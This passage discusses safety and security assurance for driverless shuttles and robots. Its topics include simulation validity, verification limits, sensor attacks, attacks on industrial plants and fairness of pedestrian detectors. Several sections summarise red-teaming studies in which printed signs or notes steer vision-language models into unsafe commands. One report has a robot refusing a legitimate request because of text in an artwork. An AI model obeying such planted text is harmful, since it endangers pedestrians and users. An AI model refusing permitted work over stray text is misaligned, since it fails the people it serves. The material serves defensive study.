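R157's central requirement is harder to turn into a pass mark. An active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable." A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided it. The regulation applies this test to three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes.

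As a simplified example of the test, suppose the model driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 20 metres a second cuts in front of one travelling at 30, so the gap closes at 10 metres a second. The gap shrinks by 12 metres while the driver reacts and by 10²/(2 × 7) = 7.1 metres during braking, so the driver needs a gap of about 19 metres to avoid a collision. A system that crashes when the gap was 25 metres fails because the collision was preventable, but one that crashes from 15 metres may still pass. If the model driver reacts in 0.8 seconds, the required gap falls to about 15 metres, so a system that crashes from 17 metres passes when compared with the slower driver and fails when compared with the faster one. R157 provides two driver models, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated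 vehicles* from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines *foreseeable* as having a likelihood of occurring in real traffic above some threshold, which someone still has to choose. Its method fits a smooth probability curve to recorded values, such as the gaps that drivers leave when they cut in, draws simulated cases from the curve and counts how many times the model driver avoids a collision. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) objects to an earlier step, in which R157 assumes particular quantities for describing each scenario without examining whether they are the right ones. If a description leaves out whether the other driver brakes after cutting in, drawing more samples will not test that case.

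The test could also be too lenient on a shuttle. When someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the model driver at 30 km/h covers all 10 metres before braking, so the collision counts as unpreventable. But a careful driver would already have slowed down beside the parked vans, as the shuttle's safety case requires. R157 separately requires systems to anticipate critical situations.

The shuttles could not be approved under R157 because it excludes streets with pedestrians. The broader UN rules of June 2026 cover such vehicles. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

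### When to believe a simulation

Simulators let engineers test dangerous situations many times, such as a child running into the road, without hurting anyone. The danger is the reality gap, the difference between a simulated run and the same run in the real world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two effects of this gap. A simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence, while one that is harder gives false alarms, and engineers spend time repairing faults that exist only in the simulator.

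An experiment by some of the same researchers measured both. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a simulated copy of a small model car and its indoor track. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, trained on 50 laps of real driving. The other was modular: it found obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it. Both drove the same courses in four modes:

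- in the real world;
- entirely in simulation;
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data;
- in mixed reality, with virtual objects drawn into the real car's own sensor data.

On an easy course neither system failed in any mode. On a harder course, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and in a second room that the camera network had never seen, the number of runs that ended in a crash or off the track was as follows:

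| System and course | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator therefore wrongly predicted failure for the camera network on the harder course and wrongly predicted success in the new room. To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so the fault lay in perception. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far at the same throttle and turned left too tightly, but once perception was perfect, these errors did not affect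 whether it crashed.

This is good evidence that simulator results can be misleading, but weaker evidence of how often they are, because the tests used a toy-sized car indoors and few runs. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in both settings, all four of its failures would still occur in the real runs about 4% of the time by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the camera network's five failures in one setting and none in the other.

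The 2026 review suggests that few researchers check what matters most, which is whether the differences between simulation and reality change a test's verdict. Of the 235 studies it covers, 132 compared simulation with reality directly, but only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour. Reporting several measures does not by itself show which differences change the verdict. Only 12 studies aimed for realistic pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, compared with 50 for traffic behaviour.

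To show that the shuttle's simulation is credible, the operator should first repeat track tests in the simulator. If the two give the same verdict in 192 of 200 approaches, they agree 96% of the time, but the simulator could still have reproduced only two of ten track runs in which the detector missed the dummy. The operator should therefore report agreement on failures separately. It should also check the sensor model by itself, for instance by comparing how early the detector recognises the same dummy in real and simulated dusk. Finally, it should state which conditions the checks covered, since a match in dry weather does not justify relying on simulated rain. A June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool under the new UN rules.

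### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving that a statement holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody tested. The safety condition *EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S* from the discussion of emergency braking is such a statement, and its proof for the shuttle's brakes is short. Let *d* be the distance to a stationary pedestrian, *v* the speed and *a* the braking rate, and call the situation safe if *d* is at least *v*²/(2*a*). While the shuttle brakes, *d* and *v*²/(2*a*) both shrink at the rate *v*, so the difference between them stays constant. A shuttle that starts braking in a safe situation therefore stays in safe situations until it stops.

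The proof covers every speed and distance, which no track test can do. But like the earlier stopping calculation, it holds only while the brakes deliver the deceleration *a*.

To prove something about a neural network, a verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that must contain every possible output. Suppose a tiny network sets the brake command from one input *x* between 0 and 1 by computing max(0, *x*) + max(0, 1 − *x*). The output is always 1, and the operator wants a proof that it never falls below 0.9. A simple verifier bounds each term separately between 0 and 1, so it can prove only that the sum lies between 0 and 2. If it cuts the input range into ten equal pieces, the calculated range on each piece is 0.9 to 1.1, which completes the proof.

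Ten pieces were enough for one input. Cutting two inputs the same way takes 100 pieces and cutting five takes 100,000, while an image has hundreds of thousands of inputs or more. Better verifiers keep track of how the terms depend on each other, which would settle this example without any cutting. Exact methods work out whether each unit is on or off. A network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ possible on-off patterns, and although solvers can rule out most of them in groups, no known method avoids rapid growth in computing time in the worst case. Dong and colleagues give this poor scaling with model size and number of inputs as the main limitation of exact methods.

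For a small controller with a handful of inputs, such as speed, distance and road slope, an engineer can hope to prove a property over the whole operating range. For a camera network, a proof usually covers only small pixel changes to one chosen image, so it doesn't cover conditions such as rain or people in dark coats. Dong and colleagues add that a model can almost never resist every possible alteration of every input, so they prefer to estimate what proportion of alterations cause an error. This works for larger networks, but the result is a statistical estimate that depends on how the engineer draws the samples.

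Even with a faster computer, engineers could not prove that the detector finds every pedestrian. The proof would need a mathematical definition of the images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write one. Most of what engineers can prove about the shuttle today concerns what happens after detection.

### Models trained end to end

Much of this evidence depends on testing the detector by itself. In a driving model trained end to end, like the camera network in the model-car experiment, a single network turns images into a path or into steering and braking. It need not contain a list of pedestrians, so testers have no recognition distance to measure. They also cannot give a separate planner perfect information to find out whether perception caused a crash, so Lambertenghi and colleagues could do this only for the modular system. Developers can train such a network to list objects as an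 extra output, but a correct list would not prove that the steering depends on it.

Testing a shuttle takes more work when one neural network handles both perception and braking. Suppose 1,800 combinations of conditions affect perception and 20 affect braking, such as wet roads and full loads. If perception and braking are separate components, engineers can run 1,820 tests and combine the results by calculation. With one network, full coverage takes 36,000 tests, because any condition might interact with any other.

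Instead, developers score the behaviour of the whole system. In the simplest version, called open-loop testing, the model proposes a path for a recorded scene, and a program compares it with what the human driver did or checks it for collisions. The proposed path does not change what happens next in the recording, so a small drift towards the kerb, which would grow from one second to the next on the road, may barely lower the score.

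In closed-loop testing, the model's decisions move the vehicle and change the input the model receives next. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the HUGSIM benchmark, which reconstructs real streets in three dimensions from recordings and renders the view from wherever the model steers. The test has 345 scenarios. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, reports closed-loop results on HUGSIM and two similar benchmarks.

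These tests can introduce errors of their own. In *Lao Siji*'s runs of the AlpaSim benchmark, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does. If the model brakes earlier than the original driver, the car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. A pedestrian who would have stepped back from an approaching shuttle keeps walking. Overall scores, like average accuracy, can also hide dangerous failures. The self-play paper's own simulator calculates its score by subtracting the rates of collisions and of leaving the road from the completion rate. A model that completes 95% of scenarios, collides in 4% and leaves the road in 1% therefore scores 0.90, the same as a model that completes 90% with no collisions or road departures. An operator making a safety case therefore has to ask for the collision count.

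Developers often defend these simulators by showing that they rank driving models correctly, which is easier than predicting a crash rate. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator that generates the camera view with a learned model. It reports that this simulator preserves the ranking of driving models found in NuRec, which reconstructs recorded scenes, and treats this as direct evidence of faithfulness to the real world. But that argument also requires NuRec to be faithful, and the paper supports using NuRec as a stand-in for the real world mainly close to the recorded path, which a dangerous model is likely to leave.

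Research on robot arms has gone further, because a tabletop can be reset exactly. *DREAM* (2026) compared three robot control models on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and packing fruit, both in a reconstructed scene and on the real robot with matching layouts. The reconstruction ranked the three models correctly on both tasks, though a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six on any one task. Its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low, except for one model on one task, where they matched the real robot's. Underestimating success is safer than overestimating it, but the same can't be assumed of other simulations, since the simulated model car was too optimistic in two of the four comparisons above.

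Full-size vehicles rarely get even this check. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that it did not run controlled road tests of its models because traffic at a real intersection never repeats itself, controlling that traffic artificially could endanger other people, and fitting a research model to a real vehicle takes substantial engineering. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), many studies stop at a simulator, replayed recordings or small-scale vehicles, or run the model in "shadow mode", where its decisions do not control the car. The strongest evidence on end-to-end driving is therefore likely to be inside the companies that run full-size vehicles with it, where outsiders cannot easily examine it.

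An operator with an end-to-end shuttle could still test on a track how it approaches people. The operator would record whether the shuttle stopped and how much room it left, in daylight and at dusk, for people in light and dark clothing, and repeat all the tests after each retraining. Regulators have not settled what else to ask for. An agenda of the UN group on automated driving, summarised at GlobalAutoRegs, lists end-to-end systems among the topics still to discuss. A US expert committee found in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that safety-critical uses of machine learning need new test methods, and argued that manufacturers should have to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use.

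## What attack experiments show about security

The shuttle operator's figure of one serious miss in 20,000 approaches, or three or four a year, applies only when nobody is trying to cause a miss. Suppose someone finds a roadside pattern that makes the detector miss half the pedestrians who stand in front of it, and puts it up at a crossing where the shuttles meet 20 people a day. The detector would then miss ten people a day. Even with the radar brake, one serious miss in fifty ends in a collision, so a shuttle would hit someone about every five days until the operator found the pattern. This would happen even though the detector and its test results had not changed.

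Rates can support a safety claim because rain, dusk and dark coats do not change in response to the operator's precautions, but attackers adapt to them. The earlier reasoning that *n* hours without failure can justify about 10*n* more does not hold for attacks, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes defenders as uncertain about the whole system, while an attacker needs only one gap that they missed.

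A security claim therefore has to describe the attacker. For the shuttles it might read: "Until 1 September, nobody with at most a month to prepare and no access to the software can use printed material at the roadside to make a shuttle keep driving towards a pedestrian." The claim may be false for an attacker with a year to prepare, a stolen copy of the software or a laser.

### Ranking the ways in

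Engineers use threat analysis to decide which attackers to worry about. ISO/SAE 21434, the main cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, calls the procedure threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list what is worth protecting, work out what harm would follow if an attacker got control of it, and trace the paths an attacker could take. They then rate each path for severity and feasibility. Feasibility usually depends on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access the attack needs. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to run a management system for this work, covering development, production and vehicles already on the road.

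For the shuttles, with invented scores from 1 to 4, the result might look like this:

| Point of attack | What could happen | Severity | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A roadside pattern or a laser makes a shuttle misjudge the street | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Remote operation | An intruder halts all ten shuttles by radio | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Updates | The shuttles install software that an attacker has altered | 4 | 2 | 8 |
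| Learned model | An attacker obtains a copy of the detector and searches it for blind spots | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Training data | Altered images give the detector a hidden weakness | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The ranking helps the operator decide what to fix first, but the scores are judgments and the rows affect one another. For example, someone who steals a copy of the detector (fourth row) can use it to design a better roadside pattern, which makes the attack in the first row more feasible.

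It is easy to overestimate how hard an attack is. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), lists ten published attacks on vehicle hardware. In one of them, researchers needed about three days and 300,000 attempts to extract the complete software of an instrument cluster. That effort might deter someone who wants to harm one car, but the guide marks the attack as scalable because an attacker can reuse the result on other vehicles.

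The guide also proposes a rule for when engineers may rely on judgment about feasibility and when they must demonstrate that a part resists attack. Under the guide's assumptions, the rule would have required a demonstration in all ten cases. Because all ten attacks succeeded, these cases can't show whether the rule also requires expensive tests of parts that would have resisted attack.

### Attacks on real cars

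Published research on attacks has a similar bias towards success. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, is an exception. The researchers tested three published methods of making stickers that hide a traffic sign from image recognition on four production cars from best-selling US brands. Because carmakers keep their software secret, they designed the stickers against two publicly available image-recognition models and tested whether the stickers also worked on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign (stop or 25 mph), method and model, with three runs each.

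The cars recognised the signs every time when there were no stickers. Two of the 30 combinations with stickers hid the sign every time, and the other 28 never did. The attacks' average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

Part of the reason may be that three of the four cars remembered signs. After seeing a sign for as little as one second, they kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the researchers had hidden it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker must work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If the car checks ten independent images and the sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each, the chance that it hides the sign in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The car has to accept a fake sign only once, so a fake with a 10% chance of fooling it in each image succeeds about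 65% of the time. Real images of the same sign are not independent, so the true numbers would differ, but a success rate per image can mislead in either direction. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier result in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on the complete driving system.

The 6.7% average is the wrong figure for security, because attackers choose their method and their target. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same model of car, and for its owners the relevant figure is 100%. Wang and colleagues also drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, which gave the cars longer to spot each sign than they would have in traffic, so the attacks might work better at normal speed. However, they recorded only whether the car displayed the sign, so they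 did not show that any car would have driven through a junction.

Researchers have also attacked other sensors on moving vehicles. Many driverless vehicles locate themselves by comparing a map with measurements from a lidar, which gauges distance with laser pulses. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers used a laser to feed false measurements to the lidar on real ground vehicles. All three popular positioning methods they tested were wrong by more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane.

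Such attacks often failed indoors and in city streets, where buildings and street furniture give the lidar plenty to match. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, greatly improved the success rate in those places by varying the false measurements over time. An operator could reasonably have argued in 2025 that a busy urban route offered some protection, and that argument would have failed a year later without any change to the vehicle or the street. The same paper describes a defence, a form of runtime monitor, that compares the position calculated from the lidar with data from the vehicle's motion sensors. It detected the new attack accurately, but the same researchers designed both, and somebody else may find an attack that drifts slowly enough to escape notice.

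Adding sensors is a good defence against accidents, because rain that blinds a camera may hardly affect a radar. It helps less against someone who attacks both at once. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of driverless vehicles and found that few had examined how a vehicle combines data from its sensors, and that there was little testing in real conditions. They also created a phantom object by attacking the camera and lidar together, but only in simulation.

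### Words that steer a machine

Some robots now plan their actions with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Because the model can read text in images, written words in the robot's surroundings can work as commands, so an attacker may not need a specially computed pattern.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed a second vehicle in front of a small robotic one, so that the correct decision was to stop. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in about 4% of cases. With a printed sign telling the vehicle to go ahead, the rate rose to 88% when the sign was on the vehicle in front and to about 93% when it stood to one side. For InternVL, an openly available model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42% for the same two sign positions. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation included the risk of a collision, but its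 command was still to proceed.

These rates are for dangerous commands, not crashes, because the researchers scored the models largely on photographs from the vehicle's camera. They also assumed that the attacker knew the model's standing instructions and could practise on the same model beforehand. The signs' wording and colours mattered, and some plainer signs failed. In a separate test, the model's decisions controlled a drone in a simulated city. The drone went to a clear roof on every landing until the researchers put a misleading sign on a cluttered one, and then it went to the cluttered roof in 92% of runs.

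*Not What You Asked For* (2026) objects that such tests maximise the model's exposure to the text. Its own attack on a household-robot benchmark still made the robot pick up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested how much the attack depends on the model. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. A paper note beside the baskets carried one of 20 misleading messages. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. More explicit instructions did not help. The success rate against Gemini was 41% when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule and 21% when the command was short.

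The study's 5,670 trials cover only 567 distinct cases, each repeated ten times almost identically, and no arm moved in any of them. The large gap between the models still means that an operator can't treat a result for one model as evidence about another, or about a later version of the same model.

### Attacks in the safety case

If safety engineers and security engineers work separately, both can overlook how an attack could injure someone. The safety team justifies its list of ways the vehicle could hit a pedestrian by noting that the hazard analysis found no others, while the security team protects the radio link without asking what a false command would do to standing passengers. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a single security-informed hazard analysis, in which engineers ask how each hazard could arise by accident and then how someone could cause it deliberately.

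In the shuttle's case, this adds to the GSN diagram the goal that nobody within the stated limits can hide a pedestrian from the detector. It also creates a defeater for the radar brake, because nobody interfered with the radar in its track tests. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a British code of practice, PAS 11281, which covers the organisation, including its security culture and handling of incidents, as well as the machine. They acknowledge that security-informed safety cases are new and that many decisions still depend on expert judgment.

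One successful attack refutes a security claim, but a failed attack shows only that a particular team, with certain skills and a certain amount of time, did not succeed. The safety case should therefore record who tried, for how long and with what access. The operator should also give the claim an expiry date and list the events that would end it sooner. Bloomfield and colleagues propose repeating the analysis periodically, after any update to a safety-related component, and whenever new information about threats appears.

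Dykstra proposes measuring how quickly an organisation reacts to such events, and calls this invalidation latency. If a paper describing a relevant attack appears on 3 March and the operator withdraws its claim on 24 March, the latency is 21 days. In that time the shuttles would meet about 4,200 pedestrians while the operator was still making a claim that no longer held.

Safety and security assurance can also conflict. Suppose a supplier finds a flaw in the radio software and has a patch ready in two days. The software shares a computer with the detector, and if the patch slows that computer, the stopping distance grows. Repeating the full set of track tests would take about 19 working days. A safety engineer would want to wait for the tests, while a security engineer would want to install the patch immediately, because attackers may learn of the flaw from the patch.

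The operator could switch off remote control until the tests are finished, if it can run the service safely without it. It would have been better to put the radio software on a separate computer from the start, so that patching one computer would not require retesting the other. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering body, recommends strict control over the versions of hardware, software, data and tools in use, so that engineers can show which parts a change affects and test only those. Some operators cannot pause, as in Dykstra's example of an update to an automated insulin pump, where stopping treatment is dangerous.

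Defences can also create hazards. Samarakoon and colleagues blocked every attack by masking all text in the image before the model saw it, while telling the model to ignore written instructions blocked 75% to 100%, depending on the model. But masking text also hides warnings from a robot. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o ignored a handwritten note that the paint on a toy was wet, and in another trial it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The researchers' own filter handled both cases correctly, but two cases are only an illustration. Burbano and colleagues add that a vehicle on a street can't accept instructions only from approved people, because it has to obey a stranger holding a sign at a roadworks.

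### Industrial plants and the age of evidence

Factories, power stations and waterworks run pumps, valves and furnaces with computers known as operational technology. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with other US agencies and partners from six countries, published guidance on adding AI to these computers, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Two of the risks CISA names are models that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety process. For example, a dosing model trained on a waterworks' summer data might drift when the river turns cold, and a model that can change a valve setting directly might bypass the alarm that should have stopped it.

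According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, the guidance has four principles. Operators should understand the risks that AI brings to these systems, weigh whether a given use is worth it, set up governance with continuous testing, and build in safety practices such as human oversight and incident plans. The advice is sensible, but it leaves each plant to decide how often "continuous" testing has to happen.

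Recent evaluations of AI systems as attackers suggest that a security finding may hold for only weeks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model to be bad at such attacks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reported that by 13 May the model had become the first to complete the simulation, succeeding in about three of ten attempts. That account is second-hand and marks its own figures as unconfirmed. Even without it, a failed trial would be weak evidence, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about one in four.

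A plant that cited the April result in its safety case would have had to withdraw the claim within about a month, even though the plant itself had not changed. Threat analysts rate an attack as difficult partly because it needs rare expertise and a lot of time, so an AI system that provides the expertise and reduces the time could make many of their ratings too optimistic at once. A plant's security claims may therefore need to expire whenever a much more capable model appears, as well as on fixed dates.

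AISI tested the model on simulated networks and concluded that it "can exploit systems with weak security posture", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI recommended regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging, which plants already needed. It also expects AI to help defenders find their own weaknesses before attackers do. That helps most where operators can patch quickly, and less at a plant that patches only during its yearly shutdown.

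### What the public can be told

Researchers who find a weakness usually tell the manufacturer first and allow time for a repair before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Wang and colleagues reported their two successful attacks to the maker of the affected car and agreed with the companies not to identify the cars. Their paper lists five models, of which they tested four, so owners of these models can't tell whether theirs is the one that missed the stop signs.

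Such secrecy protects drivers while a repair is under way. It does little to stop attackers here, because they would need to try only five models, and it keeps from the owner information she could use, for instance to rely less on the feature. Once the manufacturer has repaired the fault, or decided not to, there is little reason to withhold the name.

Burbano and colleagues, by contrast, released their code and data. Robot makers can use the code to test their products, but attackers can use it too. Secrecy would do little to prevent attacks that consist of a few written words, because anyone can write a sign.

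An operator can decide what to publish by asking what a reader could do with each fact. An attacker can use the location of an unrepaired flaw, the exact pattern that fools a detector or the key to a radio link. The public has more use for facts such as how serious a weakness is, who tested the system and when the claim expires. The shuttle operator could publish a statement like this: "In May, an independent team spent 20 days attacking our shuttles. It found three ways to halt a shuttle and none to make one drive at a person. We have repaired two, and we have restricted remote commands until we repair the third. The next test is in November." Residents would learn that the service isn't perfect and that somebody is checking it, without an attacker learning much.

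The operator could still use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing weakness. Residents can't tell when this happens, because the evidence would be in the part withheld from them. A regulator with the full test report can tell, if it asks for a reason for each omission and sets a date to review it. The same applies when companies redact crash reports. Bloomfield and colleagues also want policies that reward manufacturers and operators for taking part in open evaluation, because a company that admits a weakness may otherwise look less secure than competitors that stay silent.

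## How ethical concerns are assessed

The shuttle operator's safety case allows one collision with a pedestrian every ten years. It doesn't show whether that pedestrian is more likely to be a child or a wheelchair user, whether she ever rode a shuttle, or who will answer for her injury. An assessor can examine ethical concerns like these by asking questions that evidence could answer:

| Question | Evidence |
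|---|---|
| Who benefits, and who bears the risk? | Passenger counts by district; a list of the groups who use the street |
| Are some groups at greater risk? | Miss rates and detection distances for children, wheelchair users and others |
| Did the people concerned agree? | Notices, hearings, objections, and the changes they led to |
| Who answers for harm? | Contracts, insurance, logs of remote commands |

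### The York argument

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the York tradition of safety cases to cover ethical questions together. Its top claim is that using the system for its purpose, in its intended setting, is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Somebody will object to almost any decision, so an objection defeats the claim only if it has good grounds, for example that one group is put in danger so that another can save money.

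The premises come from medical ethics: benefit, avoidance of harm, respect for autonomy, and justice. To assess benefit, the operator lists the groups that gain from the shuttles, what each gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them, then monitors whether it lasts. For example, passengers might get a bus every ten minutes instead of every thirty. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits," so cleaner air for residents counts only if the operator can show that the shuttles replace cars.

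The existing safety case belongs under avoidance of harm, as do harms that safety engineers have usually left out, such as the anxiety of crossing in front of a driverless vehicle and the loss of privacy for people its cameras film. Porter and colleagues concede that nobody has settled how to measure such harms or how much of them is tolerable.

Respect for autonomy means that people keep some control over their own lives. The shuttles should not deceive people or push them into things, for instance by creeping forward at a crossing until pedestrians give up and wait. They should respond to considerations that the people around them would endorse. Those people should also be able to consent or opt out, and to stop or avoid a shuttle that malfunctions.

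The premise about justice directly supports the top claim, and it draws on the other three. The operator sets out what each group gains, risks and controls:

| Group | Benefit | Risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Frequent, cheap travel | Collisions, hard braking | Can travel another way |
| Residents who never ride | Perhaps cleaner air | Collisions, filming | Can only avoid the street |
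| Wheelchair users, if the shuttles have no ramp | None | Collisions, perhaps at a higher rate | Can only avoid the street |
| Drivers of the old minibuses | None | Loss of work | None |

No group may bear only risk, and a group that gains very little must receive more benefit or compensation. The operator would therefore have to fit ramps and offer the drivers retraining or other work. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that the operator should not deploy the system if it can't remove such an imbalance. The operator also checks that the service does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and affected people move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, with an independent person such as an ethicist present. They stop when nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

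Transparency supports all four premises. For example, residents can't judge the benefits without the passenger counts. The information has to be true, relevant, sufficient and understandable. Publishing too many documents can distract readers from what a developer would prefer to hide.

Critics such as Munn regard ethical principles for AI as meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that their argument defines its terms, gives trade-offs a defined place and can draw on technical methods such as AMLAS. They expect regulators to provide enforcement, so their answer to the charge of toothlessness holds only if regulators do so. They also leave open how far the list of affected people should extend, for instance whether it includes miners who extract the metals for the sensors. Their example is a hypothetical robo-taxi service, and Preston and colleagues,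 also at York, still described the approach as ongoing work in 2025, so its practical value is unproven.

### Bystanders who never agreed

Unlike patients asked to join a medical trial, residents on the shuttle route can't, in practice, refuse to take part or withdraw. Porter and colleagues suggest that where individual consent isn't feasible, regulators may give it on people's behalf, provided the regulators are both trusted and trustworthy.

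The best argument for letting a regulator approve the shuttles without every resident's consent is that cities already license buses this way. If every resident had to agree, one person could block a service that most of the neighbours need. But a regulator acts for the whole public, most of whom will never cross the street where the shuttles run, and so may accept a risk that the people exposed to it would refuse. This objection is stronger during a trial, because the operator learns from the shuttles' mistakes, which makes residents more like research subjects than like people who live beside an approved bus route.

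A regulator's permission is a better substitute for consent if residents can change its terms. The operator could hold hearings before it sets the route, publish each objection with its reply, and keep an ordinary minibus running for people who distrust the shuttles. Residents still couldn't opt out of crossing in front of the shuttles. An emergency stop button on the outside of each shuttle would give them some physical control, but it would also let anyone strand the passengers.

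Operators can also easily consult too few people. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analysed 8,883 judgments by 135 users of wheelchairs, scooters, walkers and canes about whether they could get past pavement barriers shown in photographs. At least 80% of the users agreed in only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and mobility aid. An operator that invites one wheelchair user to its hearing therefore cannot assume that other wheelchair users would judge a kerb the same way.

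### Whom detectors miss

Several studies have found that pedestrian detectors work worse on children, beginning with *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019). For *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which two people had labelled pedestrians' age and sex by eye. In the latest version of their results, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight did worse on children. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

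Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. This would give the shuttles less warning. If the detector recognises anyone whose image exceeds a certain height, and it recognises a 1.7-metre adult from 30 metres away, it would recognise a 1.1-metre child from only 19 metres, which is less than the 21 metres required by the safety case. An operator that tested only with adult dummies would not discover this problem.

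The evidence on skin tone is inconsistent. The 2023 version of Li and colleagues' study reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. In a later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed an average of 29.7% of dark-skinned people and 30.2% of light-skinned people, and three detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. Both versions used 3,513 people with skin-tone labels, 789 of them dark-skinned, so the original finding may have depended on how the team ran or scored the detectors. Another study, cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), found that precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. Light also affected the results for sex. The detectors Li and colleagues tested missed men and women equally often by day, but at night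 they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities and found that the eight detectors they tested were more likely to miss people seen from the side and people standing with their legs together. This is worrying because a vehicle usually sees a person crossing in front of it from the side. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest gaps between groups, which suggests that accuracy and fairness need not conflict.

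All of these results come from research detectors tested on single images. As with the shuttles' five-image vote, a gap of 20 points per image could shrink over a vehicle's whole approach, or remain if the detector misses the same children every time. The companies that run driverless vehicles could measure which happens.

Even the research data on wheelchair users are thin. Widely used driving datasets do not record whether a pedestrian uses a mobility aid, so nobody can use their labels to calculate how often detectors miss wheelchair users. DREDF (2022), a US disability-rights organisation, called the evidence of problems anecdotal. It gave the example of a test with images of a woman who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet, a way of moving that differs from what detectors are trained on.

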